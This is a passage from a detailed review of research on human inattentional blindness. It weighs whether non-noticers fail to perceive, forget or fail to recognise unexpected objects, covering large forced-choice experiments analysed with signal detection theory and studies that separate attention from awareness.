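In 2000 the psychologist Daniel Simons, known for the gorilla film, suggested another possibility, inattentional agnosia (agnosia is an inability to recognise what one perceives). As Nartker and colleagues describe it, people who aren't attending to the gorilla might perceive only simple visual features, so that it appears as an unrecognisable dark smudge. They would be unable to identify it however soon they were asked, but might know its colour or which side it was on. People who say they didn't notice an object do guess these features better than chance.

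Standard scoring can hide agnosia. Kreitz and colleagues classed people as inattentionally blind if they denied seeing anything, or if they said they had seen something but could not specify its location or shape. This guards against false claims of noticing, but it may count someone who saw a smudge as having seen nothing.

### What the basketball films show about forgetting

Simons and Chabris thought blindness more plausible than amnesia, partly because of how participants responded to hints. The experimenters first asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual, and finally whether they had seen a gorilla, or a woman with an umbrella, walk across the screen. None of the 88 people who had missed the figure remembered it, even when asked about it directly.

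The same kind of hint helped people remember in another experiment. A woman carrying a basketball asked a passer-by for directions, and a group of people walked between them and secretly took the ball away. Only a minority of passers-by reported that the ball had gone. When the experimenter mentioned a basketball, however, most of the others remembered it and could describe its unusual colouring. They had stored a memory of the ball but needed a cue to retrieve it. Viewers who had not reported the gorilla could not remember it even with a cue. This suggests that they had not stored it in a form they could retrieve, but it does not show whether they had experienced it.

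Simons and Chabris also argued that people who had seen the gorilla and forgotten it would be less astonished by the replay, which made some viewers exclaim, "I missed that?!" But someone who had completely forgotten the gorilla would have no memory of it to reduce the surprise. They also argued that detecting unusual events is useful and that forgetting them immediately would defeat the purpose, but failing to see them would defeat it just as much.

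Earlier experiments with the umbrella woman provide better evidence. Robert Becklen and Daniel Cervone (1983) varied when the film stopped. When it ran to the end, 35% of participants reported the woman, and when it stopped just after she had left, 33% did. If people were forgetting her over the following seconds, more of them should have reported her when the film stopped earlier. In a third version, the film stopped when she was halfway across, so she was in the last image they saw. Only 7% mentioned her, although participants described the scene accurately, including the players' positions.

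Part of the drop to 7% may have come from showing her for only half as long. Even so, these results are strong evidence against forgetting that takes several seconds. They are weaker evidence against faster forgetting. Iconic memory lasts a fraction of a second, and a question takes a second or more to ask and understand, so participants could have forgotten an unattended experience before they understood the question.

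Simons and Chabris also argue that the gorilla was visible long enough for viewers to take another look and so form a lasting memory. In *Now or never*, Wood and Simons (2019) varied how long an unexpected object stayed on the screen. People who noticed it did so soon after it appeared, and doubling or tripling its time on the screen barely affected the chance of noticing it. If viewers experienced the object throughout, and each moment gave them a new chance to store it, longer exposure should have produced more reports. A defender of amnesia can answer that storage requires attention, so more time without attention adds nothing. The result is equally a problem for a version of the blindness account in which the visual system slowly gathers evidence until the object becomes conscious.

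Differences between people have not done much to settle the question either. If reports failed because working memory was full, people with more capacity might notice more. Kreitz and colleagues found only a weak relation between capacity and noticing, and only for still displays in which the object appeared near the cross. They suggest that noticing depends more on chance processes common to everyone than on stable abilities. This makes it unlikely that reports fail simply because working memory is full, but amnesia can also occur when working memory has room and attention never selects the object for storage.

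### Patterns that people use without reporting

Cathleen Moore and Howard Egeth (1997) measured how an unattended pattern affected people's judgements, so they did not have to rely on what people could later say about it. Participants saw two lines against a background of dots and judged which line was longer. On some trials the dots formed a pattern that produces a visual illusion. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, fins at the ends of a line make it look longer or shorter depending on which way they point. The patterns biased participants' judgements of length, although participants did not report noticing them.

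Wood and Simons (2019), in *Processing without noticing in inattentional blindness*, repeated this experiment and one by Mack and Rock with large online samples of 260 and 448 people. They confirmed that unnoticed dots affect judgements of length. They did not confirm Mack and Rock's finding that an unnoticed word makes people more likely to complete a word stem with it, so the evidence that people process the meaning of unreported words is less secure. (Brain imaging of ignored words addresses the same question.)

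The biased judgements rule out only the most extreme form of blindness, a total failure of visual processing. The visual system grouped the dots early enough to influence a judgement on the same trial, so the pattern had registered even though the person later answered "no". Nartker and colleagues cite the result as evidence for amnesia, because the pattern was in some sense seen. But the brain may have grouped the dots without the person experiencing the pattern, in which case there was no experience to forget. The result also fits agnosia, since the person could have experienced the dots as texture without recognising a shape in them.

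### Asking while the object is still there

An accident helped Ward and Scholl find a way out of Wolfe's dilemma. Scholl was running an experiment with an unexpected red cross and left the room for a few minutes. When he came back, he watched for the cross over the next participants' shoulders and saw nothing unexpected. He reported a bug in the program to his colleague Steven Most, who explained that he had switched the computers to a version with a green triangle. Scholl had missed the triangle even though he was watching for an unexpected object, because he was expecting the cross.

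In Ward and Scholl's first experiment, participants counted how often white letters crossed a line while black letters moved among them. On the fourth trial, a grey cross drifted across the screen for five seconds. The researchers kept the 100 people who missed it, told them about it and instructed them to watch for further surprises. The cross appeared on two later trials. On the tenth trial, a black letter E crossed the screen in the opposite direction, and the researchers began asking questions as soon as it had gone. Twenty-nine of the 100 missed the E. For a control group of another 100, the familiar grey cross appeared again on the tenth trial, and only 16 missed it.

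In the second experiment, participants had to press the space bar as soon as they saw anything different or unexpected. The new objects were dark red or dark blue, unlike anything else in the display. Thirteen of 100 people missed the novel object, neither pressing the bar for it nor reporting it when asked afterwards, and four of 100 missed a familiar one. Some participants had stopped pressing for objects that no longer surprised them, so Ward and Scholl also analysed only those who had pressed the bar for an earlier object. Of these, 12% missed the novel object and 1% missed the familiar one. Ward and Scholl concluded that inattentional blindness is a failure of conscious perception from moment to moment, not a form of amnesia or inaccessibility.

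Their results exclude ordinary forgetting for the people who missed the last object. It was visible for five seconds, and they could have pressed a key while looking at it, without having to remember it. Very rapid forgetting is harder to exclude. A key press still takes a few hundred milliseconds, and the information must first reach the systems that decide and act. If each momentary experience faded before then, the person would never press. Such forgetting is somewhat plausible, since people sometimes fail to report even a feature they attended to a moment earlier. But here it would have to happen repeatedly for five seconds, with the object in plain view. Simons and Chabris remark that forgetting this fast would be inseparable from the act of perceiving.

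Asking immediately therefore rules out forgetting over seconds, but not forgetting within a fraction of a second. Amnesia that fast is hard to distinguish from Block's inaccessibility, which also predicts that the person will not press the key. Ward and Scholl's claim to have ruled out inaccessibility does not follow from their data. The data do not rule out agnosia either, especially in the first experiment, where the black E moved among black Ls and Ts. A participant could have seen another black letter without recognising that it was new.

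It is also unclear how far the conclusion applies to the original gorilla experiment. By the standard of Hults and colleagues, these later trials tested divided attention, because participants knew that something might appear. All 100 people in the second experiment had missed the first object, but 87 of them noticed the last. By then they expected surprises and could report them immediately. Either change could explain the improvement, so the experiment does not show whether people failed to experience the first object or failed to remember it.

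### Missing an object that one expects

Rensink (2025), in the conference abstract *Basic Characteristics of Inattentional Blindness*, describes an experiment that did not rely on surprise. Observers tracked moving items, and in half of the trials a test item appeared for 0.1 to 0.6 seconds. Each condition had 30 observers, who each completed 300 trials. If a lack of expectation causes inattentional blindness, these observers should have seen nearly every test item. Rensink concludes that the cause is instead a lack of attention. Ward and Scholl's finding that wrong expectations increase misses need not conflict with this, because expectations may influence what people attend to.

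To separate blindness from amnesia, Rensink used test items that could direct the observer's attention, such as a plain arrow or an arrow inside a circle. If people experienced an arrow and then forgot it, it should have had its normal effect before they forgot it, so arrows reported as unseen should work just like arrows reported as seen. Rensink found instead that observers were slower to extract the elements of the figure when they reported no experience of it. He infers that the misses mostly reflect a failure of perception.

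This is evidence against the idea that people have a normal, complete experience of the item and lose it afterwards. But this inference holds only if forgotten experiences start out as clear and complete as remembered ones. A faint or fragmentary experience might both guide attention more slowly and be easier to forget. Agnosia would also explain the delay, since someone who saw an arrow and a circle as a jumble of lines would need longer to use the arrow. The result does not rule out inaccessibility either, because we would not expect an experience cut off from the systems that control attention to direct attention normally.

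## Forced choices: what non-noticers can still report

Most of the evidence so far depends on people who answer "no" when an experimenter asks whether they noticed something. A forced choice can reveal impressions too faint to justify a "yes". The experimenter says there was an extra object and makes the person choose, for example, between left and right. If non-noticers know nothing about the object, about half will choose the correct side. If clearly more than half do, some of them have information that they did not report at first.

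This takes many people, because an experimenter can surprise each one only once. When Moore and Egeth asked a two-option question about their dot patterns, 55% of participants answered correctly, which in a small group could easily be luck. In 2022 Nobre and colleagues reviewed the published studies of this kind and found signs that negative results had gone unpublished. Once they corrected for this, the apparent effects disappeared, and they called for large, preregistered experiments. Nartker and colleagues responded with five online experiments on more than 25,000 people.

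### Separating sensitivity from caution

Nartker and colleagues analysed the answers with signal detection theory. The theory applies to problems like listening for a knock at the door while it rains. The rain makes varying amounts of knock-like sound, and a real knock adds to it, so a knock during a quiet moment can sound fainter than the rain alone during a loud one. The listener therefore has to choose a criterion, which is how much knock-like sound she needs to hear before she goes to the door. Lowering the criterion makes her miss fewer visitors but go to the door more often when nobody is there.

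Two proportions describe her performance. The hit rate, H, is how often she says "yes" when there is a knock. The false alarm rate, FA, is how often she says "yes" when there is none. A high hit rate alone proves little, since someone who always says "yes" never misses a visitor. The theory combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity, d′, and a measure of the criterion, c:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

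c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1, and 0.16 becomes about −1. One bell curve represents the evidence from noise alone, and another represents noise plus a signal. The distance between their peaks is d′, which is zero for someone who cannot tell the two situations apart. The criterion c is measured from the midpoint between the peaks, and a positive value means the person leans towards "no".

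To find a false alarm rate, the experimenter has to ask some people about an object that never appeared. In the fifth experiment, an unexpected object appeared for 8,069 people, and 5,730 of them said they had noticed something, a hit rate of 0.71. No unexpected object appeared for another 2,761 people, but 200 of them also said they had noticed something. After a small standard correction, the false alarm rate is 0.073. Since z(0.71) is about 0.55 and z(0.073) is about −1.45, sensitivity is d′ = 0.55 + 1.45 = 2.0, and bias is c = −½(0.55 − 1.45) = 0.45. As a group, people could tell fairly well whether there had been an extra object, but they were reluctant to say they had noticed one.

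Researchers normally calculate these measures from hundreds of answers by one person. Nartker and colleagues had only one critical trial per person, so they treated everyone's answers as if a single "super subject" had given them. People differ in their criteria, but they argue that these differences would make their estimate of sensitivity too low. The formulas also assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. If one were a quarter wider or narrower than the other, d′ in the example would still be between 1.9 and 2.1.

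### The five experiments

The first three experiments used Mack and Rock's task of judging which arm of a cross is longer. The cross stayed on the screen for a fifth of a second, and on the fourth trial a coloured line appeared with it near the edge of the display. In the first experiment, 107 of 374 people (28.6%) said they had noticed nothing unusual. When they then had to say which side the line had been on, 68 of them (63.6%) were right. Among people who had noticed something, 97% were right.

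The second experiment asked participants whether the line was red or blue. A third of them were shown no line, and when they had to name its colour anyway, 78% guessed blue. This preference can make the percentage of correct answers misleading, because someone shown a blue line would probably name its colour correctly even without any information about it. The measure d′ allows for this preference, and the non-noticers still showed some sensitivity to the colour. One batch of participants, tested while the recruitment website was malfunctioning, tended to choose the wrong colour. Nartker and colleagues kept these data, although leaving them out would have raised d′ from 0.38 to 0.64.

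The third experiment repeated the first with 5,296 people, who also reported how confident they were in their "yes" or "no" answers. The effect was smaller in this larger sample, with 55.8% of the non-noticers choosing the correct side.

The last two experiments used moving displays. For 17 seconds, people counted how often the black or the white squares bounced off the edges of a rectangle. In the critical trial, an extra circle or triangle travelled up or down one side for five seconds. In the fourth experiment this object was black or white, and non-noticers seemed to know its colour quite well. But people were far more likely to miss an object if its colour differed from that of the squares they were counting, and those who saw no object usually guessed that it had been the colour they were not counting. Most people who missed a black object had been counting white squares, so a guess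 of "black" would often be right even if they had seen nothing. In the fifth experiment, everyone counted white squares and the object was orange or green, two colours that people missed about equally often. Non-noticers' sensitivity to colour was 0.12, down from 0.82 in the fourth experiment.

| Experiment | Question | Non-noticers | Correct | d′ (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
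| 1, brief display | side | 107 | 63.6% | 0.51 (0.16 to 0.85) |
| 2, brief display | colour | 234 | 58.5% | 0.38 (0.03 to 0.73) |
| 3, brief display | side | 1,634 | 55.8% | about 0.2 (0.1 to 0.3) |
| 4, moving display | colour | 560 | 65.4% | 0.82 (0.61 to 1.04) |
| 4, moving display | shape | 560 | 54.1% | 0.21 (0.01 to 0.42) |
| 4, moving display | side | 560 | 52.0% | 0.07 (−0.08 to 0.22) |
| 5, moving display | colour | 2,339 | 52.5% | 0.12 (0.02 to 0.23) |
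| 5, moving display | shape | 2,339 | 54.5% | 0.23 (0.13 to 0.33) |
| 5, moving display | side | 2,339 | 50.6% | 0.03 (−0.04 to 0.11) |

(The d′ for the third experiment is a conversion from the percentage correct, and assumes no preference for left or right.)

Non-noticers showed no reliable knowledge of which side the object was on in either moving display. The interval in the fifth experiment excludes accuracy above about 53%. This is odd if non-noticers saw the object as a faint smudge, because it stayed on the same side for the whole five seconds and they should have had some idea where it was. They may have retained information about its shape but not its location, or they may have lost track of its location while everything around it was moving.

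### Degraded awareness

Nartker and colleagues conclude that inattention degrades perception and awareness without abolishing them. They regard awareness as a matter of degree and reject the idea that people see either a perfectly clear gorilla or nothing. They suggest that the visual system might include the object only in a statistical summary of the scene, register only basic features such as colour, or represent the whole object very imprecisely.

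This view differs from inattentional amnesia, which holds that people experience the object and then forget it. The authors say some forgetting may also happen, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because some features were still available when people were questioned. They also distinguish their view from inattentional agnosia, since an unexpected colour or shape would ordinarily be enough to show that an object is new.

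Their claim about awareness is more tentative than their claim about sensitivity. In an earlier version of the paper, they wrote that "the inattentionally blind can see after all". They removed that sentence after the reviewers objected, and they called the conscious-vision interpretation secondary. They now mainly claim that non-noticers as a group retain some sensitivity, whether conscious or not, and that people are cautious about saying "yes".

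### How many people were blind?

One reviewer thought the results supported a much more modest conclusion, that a yes-or-no question misclassifies a few people but most non-noticers are as blind as everyone thought. In the first experiment, 39 non-noticers chose the wrong side, so about 39 others presumably chose the right side by luck. That leaves 29 of the 68 correct answers to explain. If those 29 people saw the line, 78 of the 374 participants were blind to it, and the rate of inattentional blindness falls from 28.6% to 20.9%. The same calculation lowers the rate from 30.9% to 27.3% in the third experiment, and from 29.0% to 26.4% in the fifth, using the question about shape.

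The authors reply that the calculation assumes what they dispute, that each person either saw the line or did not. Suppose someone has to choose which of two places contains a faint patch, and she is right in 70% of trials. She might see the patch clearly in 40% of trials and guess blindly in the other 60%, getting half of those right. Or, as signal detection theory describes it, she might get some evidence from both places in every trial and choose the place where it is stronger, making errors when noise strengthens the evidence for the wrong place. There would then be no sharp line between the trials in which she saw the patch and those in which she didn't.

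This is a fair reply, but the percentages alone do not favour it, and neither do the hit and false alarm rates. The rates in the fifth experiment would be the same if about 69% of people saw the object clearly and the rest saw nothing but still said "yes" 7% of the time.

The simplest graded model also predicts more accuracy than non-noticers showed. It assumes that every participant received evidence of the same average strength, and that non-noticers were those whose evidence fell below a cautious criterion. Many of them would then have fallen only just short. Given the rates from the second experiment, the model predicts that well over 80% of non-noticers would pick the correct side of a brief display, but 64% did so in the first experiment and 56% in the third. Much of the information may have faded before the second question, or the evidence may have been far weaker for some people than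 for others, perhaps absent altogether. Both explanations are compatible with a graded view, but the second allows that some people were simply blind to the line.

The reviewer also questioned the criterion, c. With a hit rate of 71%, c would be zero only if 29% of the people shown no object claimed to have noticed one, and it is hard to imagine that many people reporting something conspicuous that wasn't there. Nartker and colleagues answer that the observed false-alarm rates, 7% in the fifth experiment and 11% in the second, are already surprisingly high, and that researchers have successfully applied signal detection theory to much more than faint signals. But a positive c does not establish that people withheld an experience, because c would also be positive if they sensibly assumed that surprises are rare.

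### Confident non-noticers

If a cautious criterion explains the results, the non-noticers who retained information should mainly be those who were unsure of their "no". People who were certain they had noticed nothing are therefore the hardest test of the claim that non-noticers retain some information, as Phillips, one of the authors, told The Transmitter. In the third experiment, 204 non-noticers gave their "no" the highest of four confidence ratings. They still did better than chance at reporting which side the line was on, with a d′ of 0.34 (interval 0.08 to 0.60).

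The raw percentages are less impressive. From the least to the most confident non-noticers, 65.6%, 58.8%, 49.4% and 56.4% chose the correct side. The first three figures fall as expected if the information gradually faded to nothing. The rise to 56.4% is hard to explain, because the second most confident group was three times as large and performed at chance. When Nartker and colleagues combined the two most confident groups, as they had planned to do if the groups were too small, 51.2% were right and d′ was a marginal 0.12.

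The reviewer pointed out that 18 of the 204 non-noticers gave ratings that looked contradictory. They were highly confident that they had noticed nothing unusual, but also highly confident about which side the unexpected object had been on. Fourteen of them chose the correct side. The reviewer suspected that they had misread the scale and proposed removing the 14 from the analysis, which would probably bring the group's accuracy down to chance.

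The authors argue that the combination is coherent, because a person can be sure that nothing was there and also sure that, if there was something, it was on the left. They also argue that if people were prone to misreading the scale, they should do so equally often after a "yes". Only 28 of the 2,677 people who were highly confident that they had noticed something gave the lowest rating for its side. The authors report that when they excluded all 18, performance dropped slightly but stayed above chance.

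Excluding all 18 is the fairer test, because removing only the 14 who answered correctly would bias the result towards chance. That leaves 101 correct answers out of 186, or 54.3%, and a group of that size could easily reach that percentage by guessing. Among the 18, guessing would produce 14 or more correct answers less than 2% of the time, so several of them probably knew where the line was. Some may have thought that a coloured line was nothing unusual in a psychology experiment. Their answers are good evidence that a confident "no" does not always mean "I saw nothing", but they do little to show that people who saw nothing retain information.

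The same reviewer suggested that this reading of the word "unusual" might explain the surplus of correct answers in general. The authors reply that the question about the moving displays did not contain the word, and non-noticers still showed some sensitivity to colour and shape. Misunderstanding therefore cannot explain the whole surplus, although it may have contributed to the larger effects in the brief displays.

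### Controls and follow-up questions

Nartker and colleagues left out the usual final trial, in which people look only for the extra object. The reviewers objected that without it, nobody can tell whether a participant missed the line through inattention, because it was too small on her screen, or because she was not paying attention to anything. The authors answered that researchers generally use the trial to discard people who fail it, and that discarding them would make the remaining non-noticers look more perceptive. The authors had already excluded people who did badly on the main task. A reviewer replied that one can run the trial without discarding anybody.

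The omission matters more for the claim that *inattention* degraded non-noticers' awareness than for the claim that they have information about the object. If they know the colour of a line, they have information about it, whatever caused them to miss it. But showing that inattention degraded their awareness requires a comparison with people who attended. Those who noticed the object answered almost perfectly, which shows that it was visible to most participants, but not that it was visible to all. Discarding participants also has a drawback, as Nartker and colleagues point out. When Wood and Simons repeated Moore and Egeth's experiment, they excluded 58% of their sample, mainly for failing to identify the pattern with full attention.

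The other main objection came from Michael Cohen, whose participants had not noticed that the edges of a scene had lost their colour. He complained that the paper misrepresents the field, and listed 18 studies that did not rely on a single yes-or-no question. His own team had asked four increasingly specific questions, ending with whether people had noticed anything different about the colours.

Nartker and colleagues reviewed all 18 and argue that none solves the problem. A series of yes-or-no questions still lets a cautious person keep saying "no", and she may be reluctant to take back her first answer. In the original gorilla experiment, only one person who said "no" to the first question reported the figure in answer to a later one. Some researchers used further questions to enlarge the group of non-noticers. Most and his colleagues, for example, counted people as blind if they said they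 had seen something but could not describe it. Others set tasks that were too hard to reveal faint impressions, such as picking the object from 12 alternatives. Nartker and colleagues are right that these methods cannot rule out that non-noticers kept a little information about what they missed, but that does not make the earlier findings wrong. Cohen's participants plainly did not realise that the colour had gone, even if some could have guessed better than chance.

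### Information without experience

A correct guess may not come from an experience. Cohen compared the results with masked priming, in which people can guess something about a briefly shown word or picture even though a pattern hides it and they say they did not see it. Another reviewer compared them with blindsight. Most non-noticers in the third experiment felt they were guessing. Half gave the lowest possible confidence rating for their choice of side, and another third gave the next lowest.

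Nartker and colleagues hold that when people with normal sight make a deliberate judgement about a feature, this is reason to think they experienced it, unless there is a compelling reason to think otherwise. They also suspect that masked priming involves faint experiences that cautious people do not report. Someone who accepts unconscious perception will not share that first assumption. Low confidence does not show whether there was an experience, since a person with a very faint experience and a person with none would both feel unsure. Sensitivity is not itself a measure of experience either, since d′ can be calculated even for a smoke alarm.

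The finding weakens a common argument that awareness requires attention. Many researchers took non-noticers to be unaware of the object and inferred that awareness depends on attention. But if people can have usable information about the object and still say "no" because their criterion for reporting it is cautious, a "no" is not enough to show that they were unaware of it. The Transmitter quotes the vision scientist Anna Kosovicheva, who was not involved in the research, making the similar point that failing to report a stimulus does not necessarily mean failing to perceive it.

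### How easily a study could miss the effect

In the two largest experiments, non-noticers answered correctly at most about six percentage points more often than they would have by guessing. A study needs a very large sample to reliably detect an effect that small.

With 560 non-noticers, as in the fourth experiment, each percentage has a margin of error of about four points either way. If another laboratory tested that many non-noticers with a brief display and 52% chose the correct side, the true figure could lie between about 48% and 56%. That would exclude an effect as large as the 63.6% in the first experiment, but not the 55.8% in the much larger third experiment. The first experiment's figure came from only 107 non-noticers, and its own interval ran from 54% to 73%.

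Finding no sensitivity to shape would be just as hard to interpret. If the true proportion of correct answers were 54.5%, as in the fifth experiment, even a study with 560 non-noticers would fail to find a significant effect more than 40% of the time.

Researchers have also begun to look for such surviving information in visual search, the kind of task that radiologists and airport security staff perform. In these tasks the missed object is one that people are trying to find, whereas in inattentional blindness it is typically irrelevant to the task. *I'll ask you again*, a conference abstract that cites the experiments of Nartker and colleagues, tests for partial knowledge of missed search targets.

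### From the group to one person

We can't tell from these percentages what any particular non-noticer experienced. Of the 107 people in the first experiment, 29 may have seen the line well enough to place it while the other 78 saw nothing, or nearly all of them may have had a trace of it that made a correct answer slightly more likely. The total would be the same either way. The Transmitter quotes Simons as saying that there may be "people who are noticers and people who are missers", or that it may be just chance who notices. Given this uncertainty, we can hardly assume that every person pooled into a super subject shared its sensitivity.

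A single answer is no more informative. On the reviewer's calculation, more than half of the non-noticers who chose the correct side did so by luck. A wrong answer does not prove blindness either. Nartker and colleagues point out that a person might press the wrong button, forget what she saw, or have been aware of the line's orientation but asked about its colour.

Asking each person several questions could in principle separate the two possibilities. If a few people saw the object clearly and the rest saw nothing, the same people should tend to get every answer right. In the fourth experiment, 65.4% of non-noticers were right about colour and 54.1% about shape, so about 35% would have got both right if the two answers were unrelated. The actual figure was 34.8%, which is above the 25% expected from blind guessing, the comparison Nartker and colleagues make, but gives no sign that correct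 answers clustered in a few people who saw the object clearly. However, the effects are so small that even a real cluster would have raised the figure by only a percentage point or two, too little to detect with 560 people.

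## Divided attention and invisible cues: can attention and experience come apart?

People whose attention was elsewhere may have experienced something they report not seeing, so inattentional blindness alone cannot settle whether experience depends on attention. Researchers can learn more by varying attention and visibility separately. Koch and Tsuchiya (2007), in *Attention and consciousness*, reviewed experiments of this kind and argued for a double dissociation between experience and top-down attention, which people direct according to their goals. On their view, people can attend to something in this way without experiencing it, and can experience something while paying almost no such attention to it.

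Koch and Tsuchiya also describe cases in which attention and visibility have opposite effects. After looking at a coloured patch for a while, people see an afterimage of it on a blank surface. Attending to the patch makes the afterimage weaker and briefer, but preventing people from seeing the patch also weakens the afterimage. This is hard to explain if attention and consciousness are a single process. Distinct processes can still depend on each other, as speaking depends on breathing.

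### Attention to unseen things

Some of the evidence for attention without experience comes from GY, a patient with blindsight. Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz (2004) had him judge the orientation of targets in his blind field. He answered faster, and no less accurately, when a cue had directed him to the target's location, so he was not trading accuracy for speed. Earlier experiments had shown that cues could direct his attention even when the cues themselves appeared in his blind field. GY denied seeing the targets, but his denial is not conclusive because he has occasional sensations, and one patient may not be typical.

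Kentridge, Nijboer and Heywood (2008), in *Attended but unseen*, tested four people with normal sight. An arrow in the centre of the screen pointed up or down. A pale red disc and a pale green disc then appeared briefly, one above the centre and one below. Two rings followed, both red or both green, each surrounding the place where a disc had been. The rings masked the discs, so people saw only the rings. They had to indicate the rings' colour as fast as possible. An unseen disc speeds up the response if it matches the rings and slows it down if it doesn't. Since the two rings were identical, the arrow could affect the response only by changing how much influence each disc had. All four people responded faster when the arrow pointed to the matching disc.

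Afterwards none mentioned the discs, even when the researchers asked directly, and a slowed-down version of the display astonished them. They might still have glimpsed the discs and forgotten them, so in a follow-up experiment each trial contained two sequences, only one with discs, and participants had to choose which. After 1,400 trials each, none did better than chance. This is stronger evidence than a denial alone that they saw nothing, because forced choices had shown that people who said they noticed nothing had still picked up some information.

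Unseen things can also attract attention. Jiang and colleagues (2006) showed erotic pictures to one eye while flickering noise in the other eye kept participants from seeing them. The 40 participants then judged which way a small pattern was tilted, and Live Science reported that they were more accurate when the pattern appeared where an erotic picture had been. Heterosexual participants showed the effect only for nudes of the opposite sex, so their visual systems must have extracted a good deal of information from pictures they did not see. According to Scientific American, the advantage disappeared when people could see the pictures, perhaps because the pictures stayed on the screen too long or people avoided looking at them.

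Attention may influence whether people process the meaning of an unseen word. In Hung, Wu and Shimojo (2020), *Task-induced attention load guides and gates unconscious semantic interference*, a hidden word that conflicted with a visible one slowed people down when they had to name the visible word, but not when they had the more demanding task of naming that word's colour.

In *Attention in the absence of consciousness?*, the philosopher Christopher Mole objects to some of this evidence. He argues that attending to a thing without experiencing some of its properties is different from attending to it without experiencing it at all. One of Koch and Tsuchiya's examples is a striped patch whose neighbours make it impossible to see which way the stripes run. Someone could attend to that patch and see it while missing only the direction of its stripes.

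A recent experiment is open to the same objection. In *Reflexive attention can be driven by monocular cues without conscious access*, Fuentes and Valle-Inclán (2026) flashed a square to one eye and then a letter to the same eye or the other one. When the letter came a tenth of a second after the square, people responded 7 to 13 milliseconds faster if it appeared to the same eye. They could not tell which eye had received the square, but they could see the square itself.

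The masked discs are a better case, because participants could not even detect them. Attention certainly changed how participants' visual systems processed the disc, although one could still say that they attended to a location, or to the ring they expected there, and not to the disc. If attention is preferential processing, this is good evidence that attention is not sufficient for experience.

That is a problem for Prinz, who holds that attention makes intermediate-level representations conscious. He could answer that attention in his sense makes a representation available to working memory, and that the arrow may have increased the disc's influence without making the disc available in this way. Either way, the disc results leave open whether attention is necessary for awareness, even if it is not sufficient. Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz allow that it may be a necessary precursor.

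### Recognising scenes while attending elsewhere

Researchers test whether attention is necessary by giving people a demanding task in the centre of a screen and measuring how well they respond to something at the edge. In *Rapid natural scene categorization in the near absence of attention* (Li, VanRullen and colleagues, 2002), participants saw five rotated letters in the centre, each a T or an L, and judged whether they were all the same or one was different. While the letters were on the screen, a photograph appeared to one side for 27 milliseconds, followed by a mask. Participants released a mouse button if the photograph contained an animal.

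Participants were right about 76% of the time when they only had to look for animals. None of them did significantly worse when they also had to judge the letters, and their accuracy on the letters did not suffer either. Recognising vehicles gave the same result. But on much simpler tasks at the edge of the screen, also judging the letters reduced accuracy to about the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy fell from 74% to 51% for telling a single T from an L, and from 78% to 51% for telling a disc with red on the left from one with red on the right.

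Participants might have looked at the photograph first and then switched their attention to the letters. Li and colleagues tested this by showing the letters for 66 milliseconds less, which reduced accuracy on them from 77% to 66%. Switching should have reduced accuracy at least as much. Practice is also an unlikely explanation. Participants trained for more than ten hours, but the test photographs were new, and the same amount of training did not help with the single letters or the discs.

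The experiment had only five participants, two of whom co-wrote the paper. Each saw about a thousand new photographs while judging the letters. That was enough to reveal a large drop in accuracy, but a drop of two or three percentage points could easily have gone undetected.

The letter task may also have left one kind of attention free. *Object detection in natural scenes* proposes that preparing to look for a category, such as animals, is a form of attention that helps the visual system pick out anything matching it. If so, Li's participants withdrew attention from the photograph's location but not from animals.

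Accuracy also doesn't prove that they experienced the animals. Koch and Tsuchiya say that people in these experiments can be confident of their choices and see the photographs, "albeit often indistinctly". But in the same article they suggest that the brain can sort photographs so quickly that people often respond before they have consciously seen anything. *Consciousness Without Attention and Large Capacity Conscious Memory, Investigated With Metacognition* (Tsuchiya, 2017) reports that when people judged faces at the edge of the screen during a demanding central task, their confidence ratings predicted better than chance whether their answers were right. This suggests that they had access to what they saw and weren't purely guessing.

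### Harder central tasks

Cohen, Alvarez and Nakayama (2011), in *Natural-Scene Perception Requires Attention*, argued that earlier experiments had not fully occupied people's attention. They had participants track moving discs, or follow a particular number in a stream of numbers and letters. On the last trial, a natural scene, such as a mountain, unexpectedly appeared in the background. Many participants did not notice it, whereas Mack and Rock had found that people could still report the gist of an unexpected photograph. APS's *New Research From Psychological Science* reports that the harder the task was, the more perception of the scene suffered. When participants knew they had to do both the main task and a scene-perception task, their perception of the scene suffered only if the main task was demanding enough.

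People can nevertheless categorise scenes extremely fast. To explain this, Cohen, Alvarez and Nakayama proposed that some processing of a scene needs no attention and can bias a decision about its category, while awareness of its gist requires at least a little attention. As *Guidance of visual attention by semantic information in real-world scenes* describes it, the proposal separates having information that favours one answer from being aware of the scene. Li's animal task measured the two together.

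### How load affects the clarity of a scene

People might see a scene less clearly than normal without missing it altogether. Kumar and Srinivasan (2026), in *Gradedness of gist perception with scenes depends on concurrent task load*, tested this by laying a ring of letters over a photograph for a tenth of a second. Participants looked for an X or an N, either among Os (low load) or among assorted letters (high load). They then said whether the scene was indoors or outdoors, and rated how clearly they had seen it from 1 ("not at all clearly") to 4 ("absolutely clearly").

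In the first experiment, the contrast of the photographs varied from 3% to 24%. Kumar and Srinivasan fitted an S-shaped curve to each person's average ratings:

f(x) = a + (b − a) / (1 + e^((c − x)/d))

Here x is the contrast, a and b are the lowest and highest levels of the curve, and c is its midpoint. A larger d makes the curve rise more gradually, which Kumar and Srinivasan take to mean that awareness is more graded. Among the 25 people whose data fitted the curve well enough, d averaged 0.029 under high load and 0.018 under low load. At these values, ratings climb from a tenth to nine tenths of the way up the curve over about 13 percentage points of contrast under high load and about 8 under low load. A second experiment with 37 people varied visual noise instead of contrast and also produced a more gradual curve under high load.

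A gradual curve does not prove that individual experiences were partial. Kumar and Srinivasan acknowledge that a smooth average can arise even if people see each scene either fully or not at all, as long as the threshold for seeing it varies from trial to trial. The individual ratings are more informative. In both experiments, people under high load gave more ratings of 2 ("brief glimpse") and fewer of 4, but there was no significant increase in ratings of 1. So the harder task seems to have made scenes less clear without making people miss them more often, although people may also have become more cautious about saying they saw a scene clearly.

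High load slightly reduced correct answers about the scenes, from 79.4% to 76.9% in the first experiment and from 79.7% to 76.6% in the second. Li's experiment could have missed a drop this small. But Kumar and Srinivasan's letters lay on top of the photograph, so participants' attention was never far from it, and no condition measured how well people saw the scenes without a letter task.

The second experiment also suggested that spare attention helps people filter out noise. For the noisiest photographs, the fitted accuracy levelled off at about 57% under high load and 60% under low load. (The paper's abstract reverses this difference.) People whose accuracy fell more in these conditions tended to show a larger change in how graded their ratings were, though the correlation was modest.

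### Is attention ever wholly absent?

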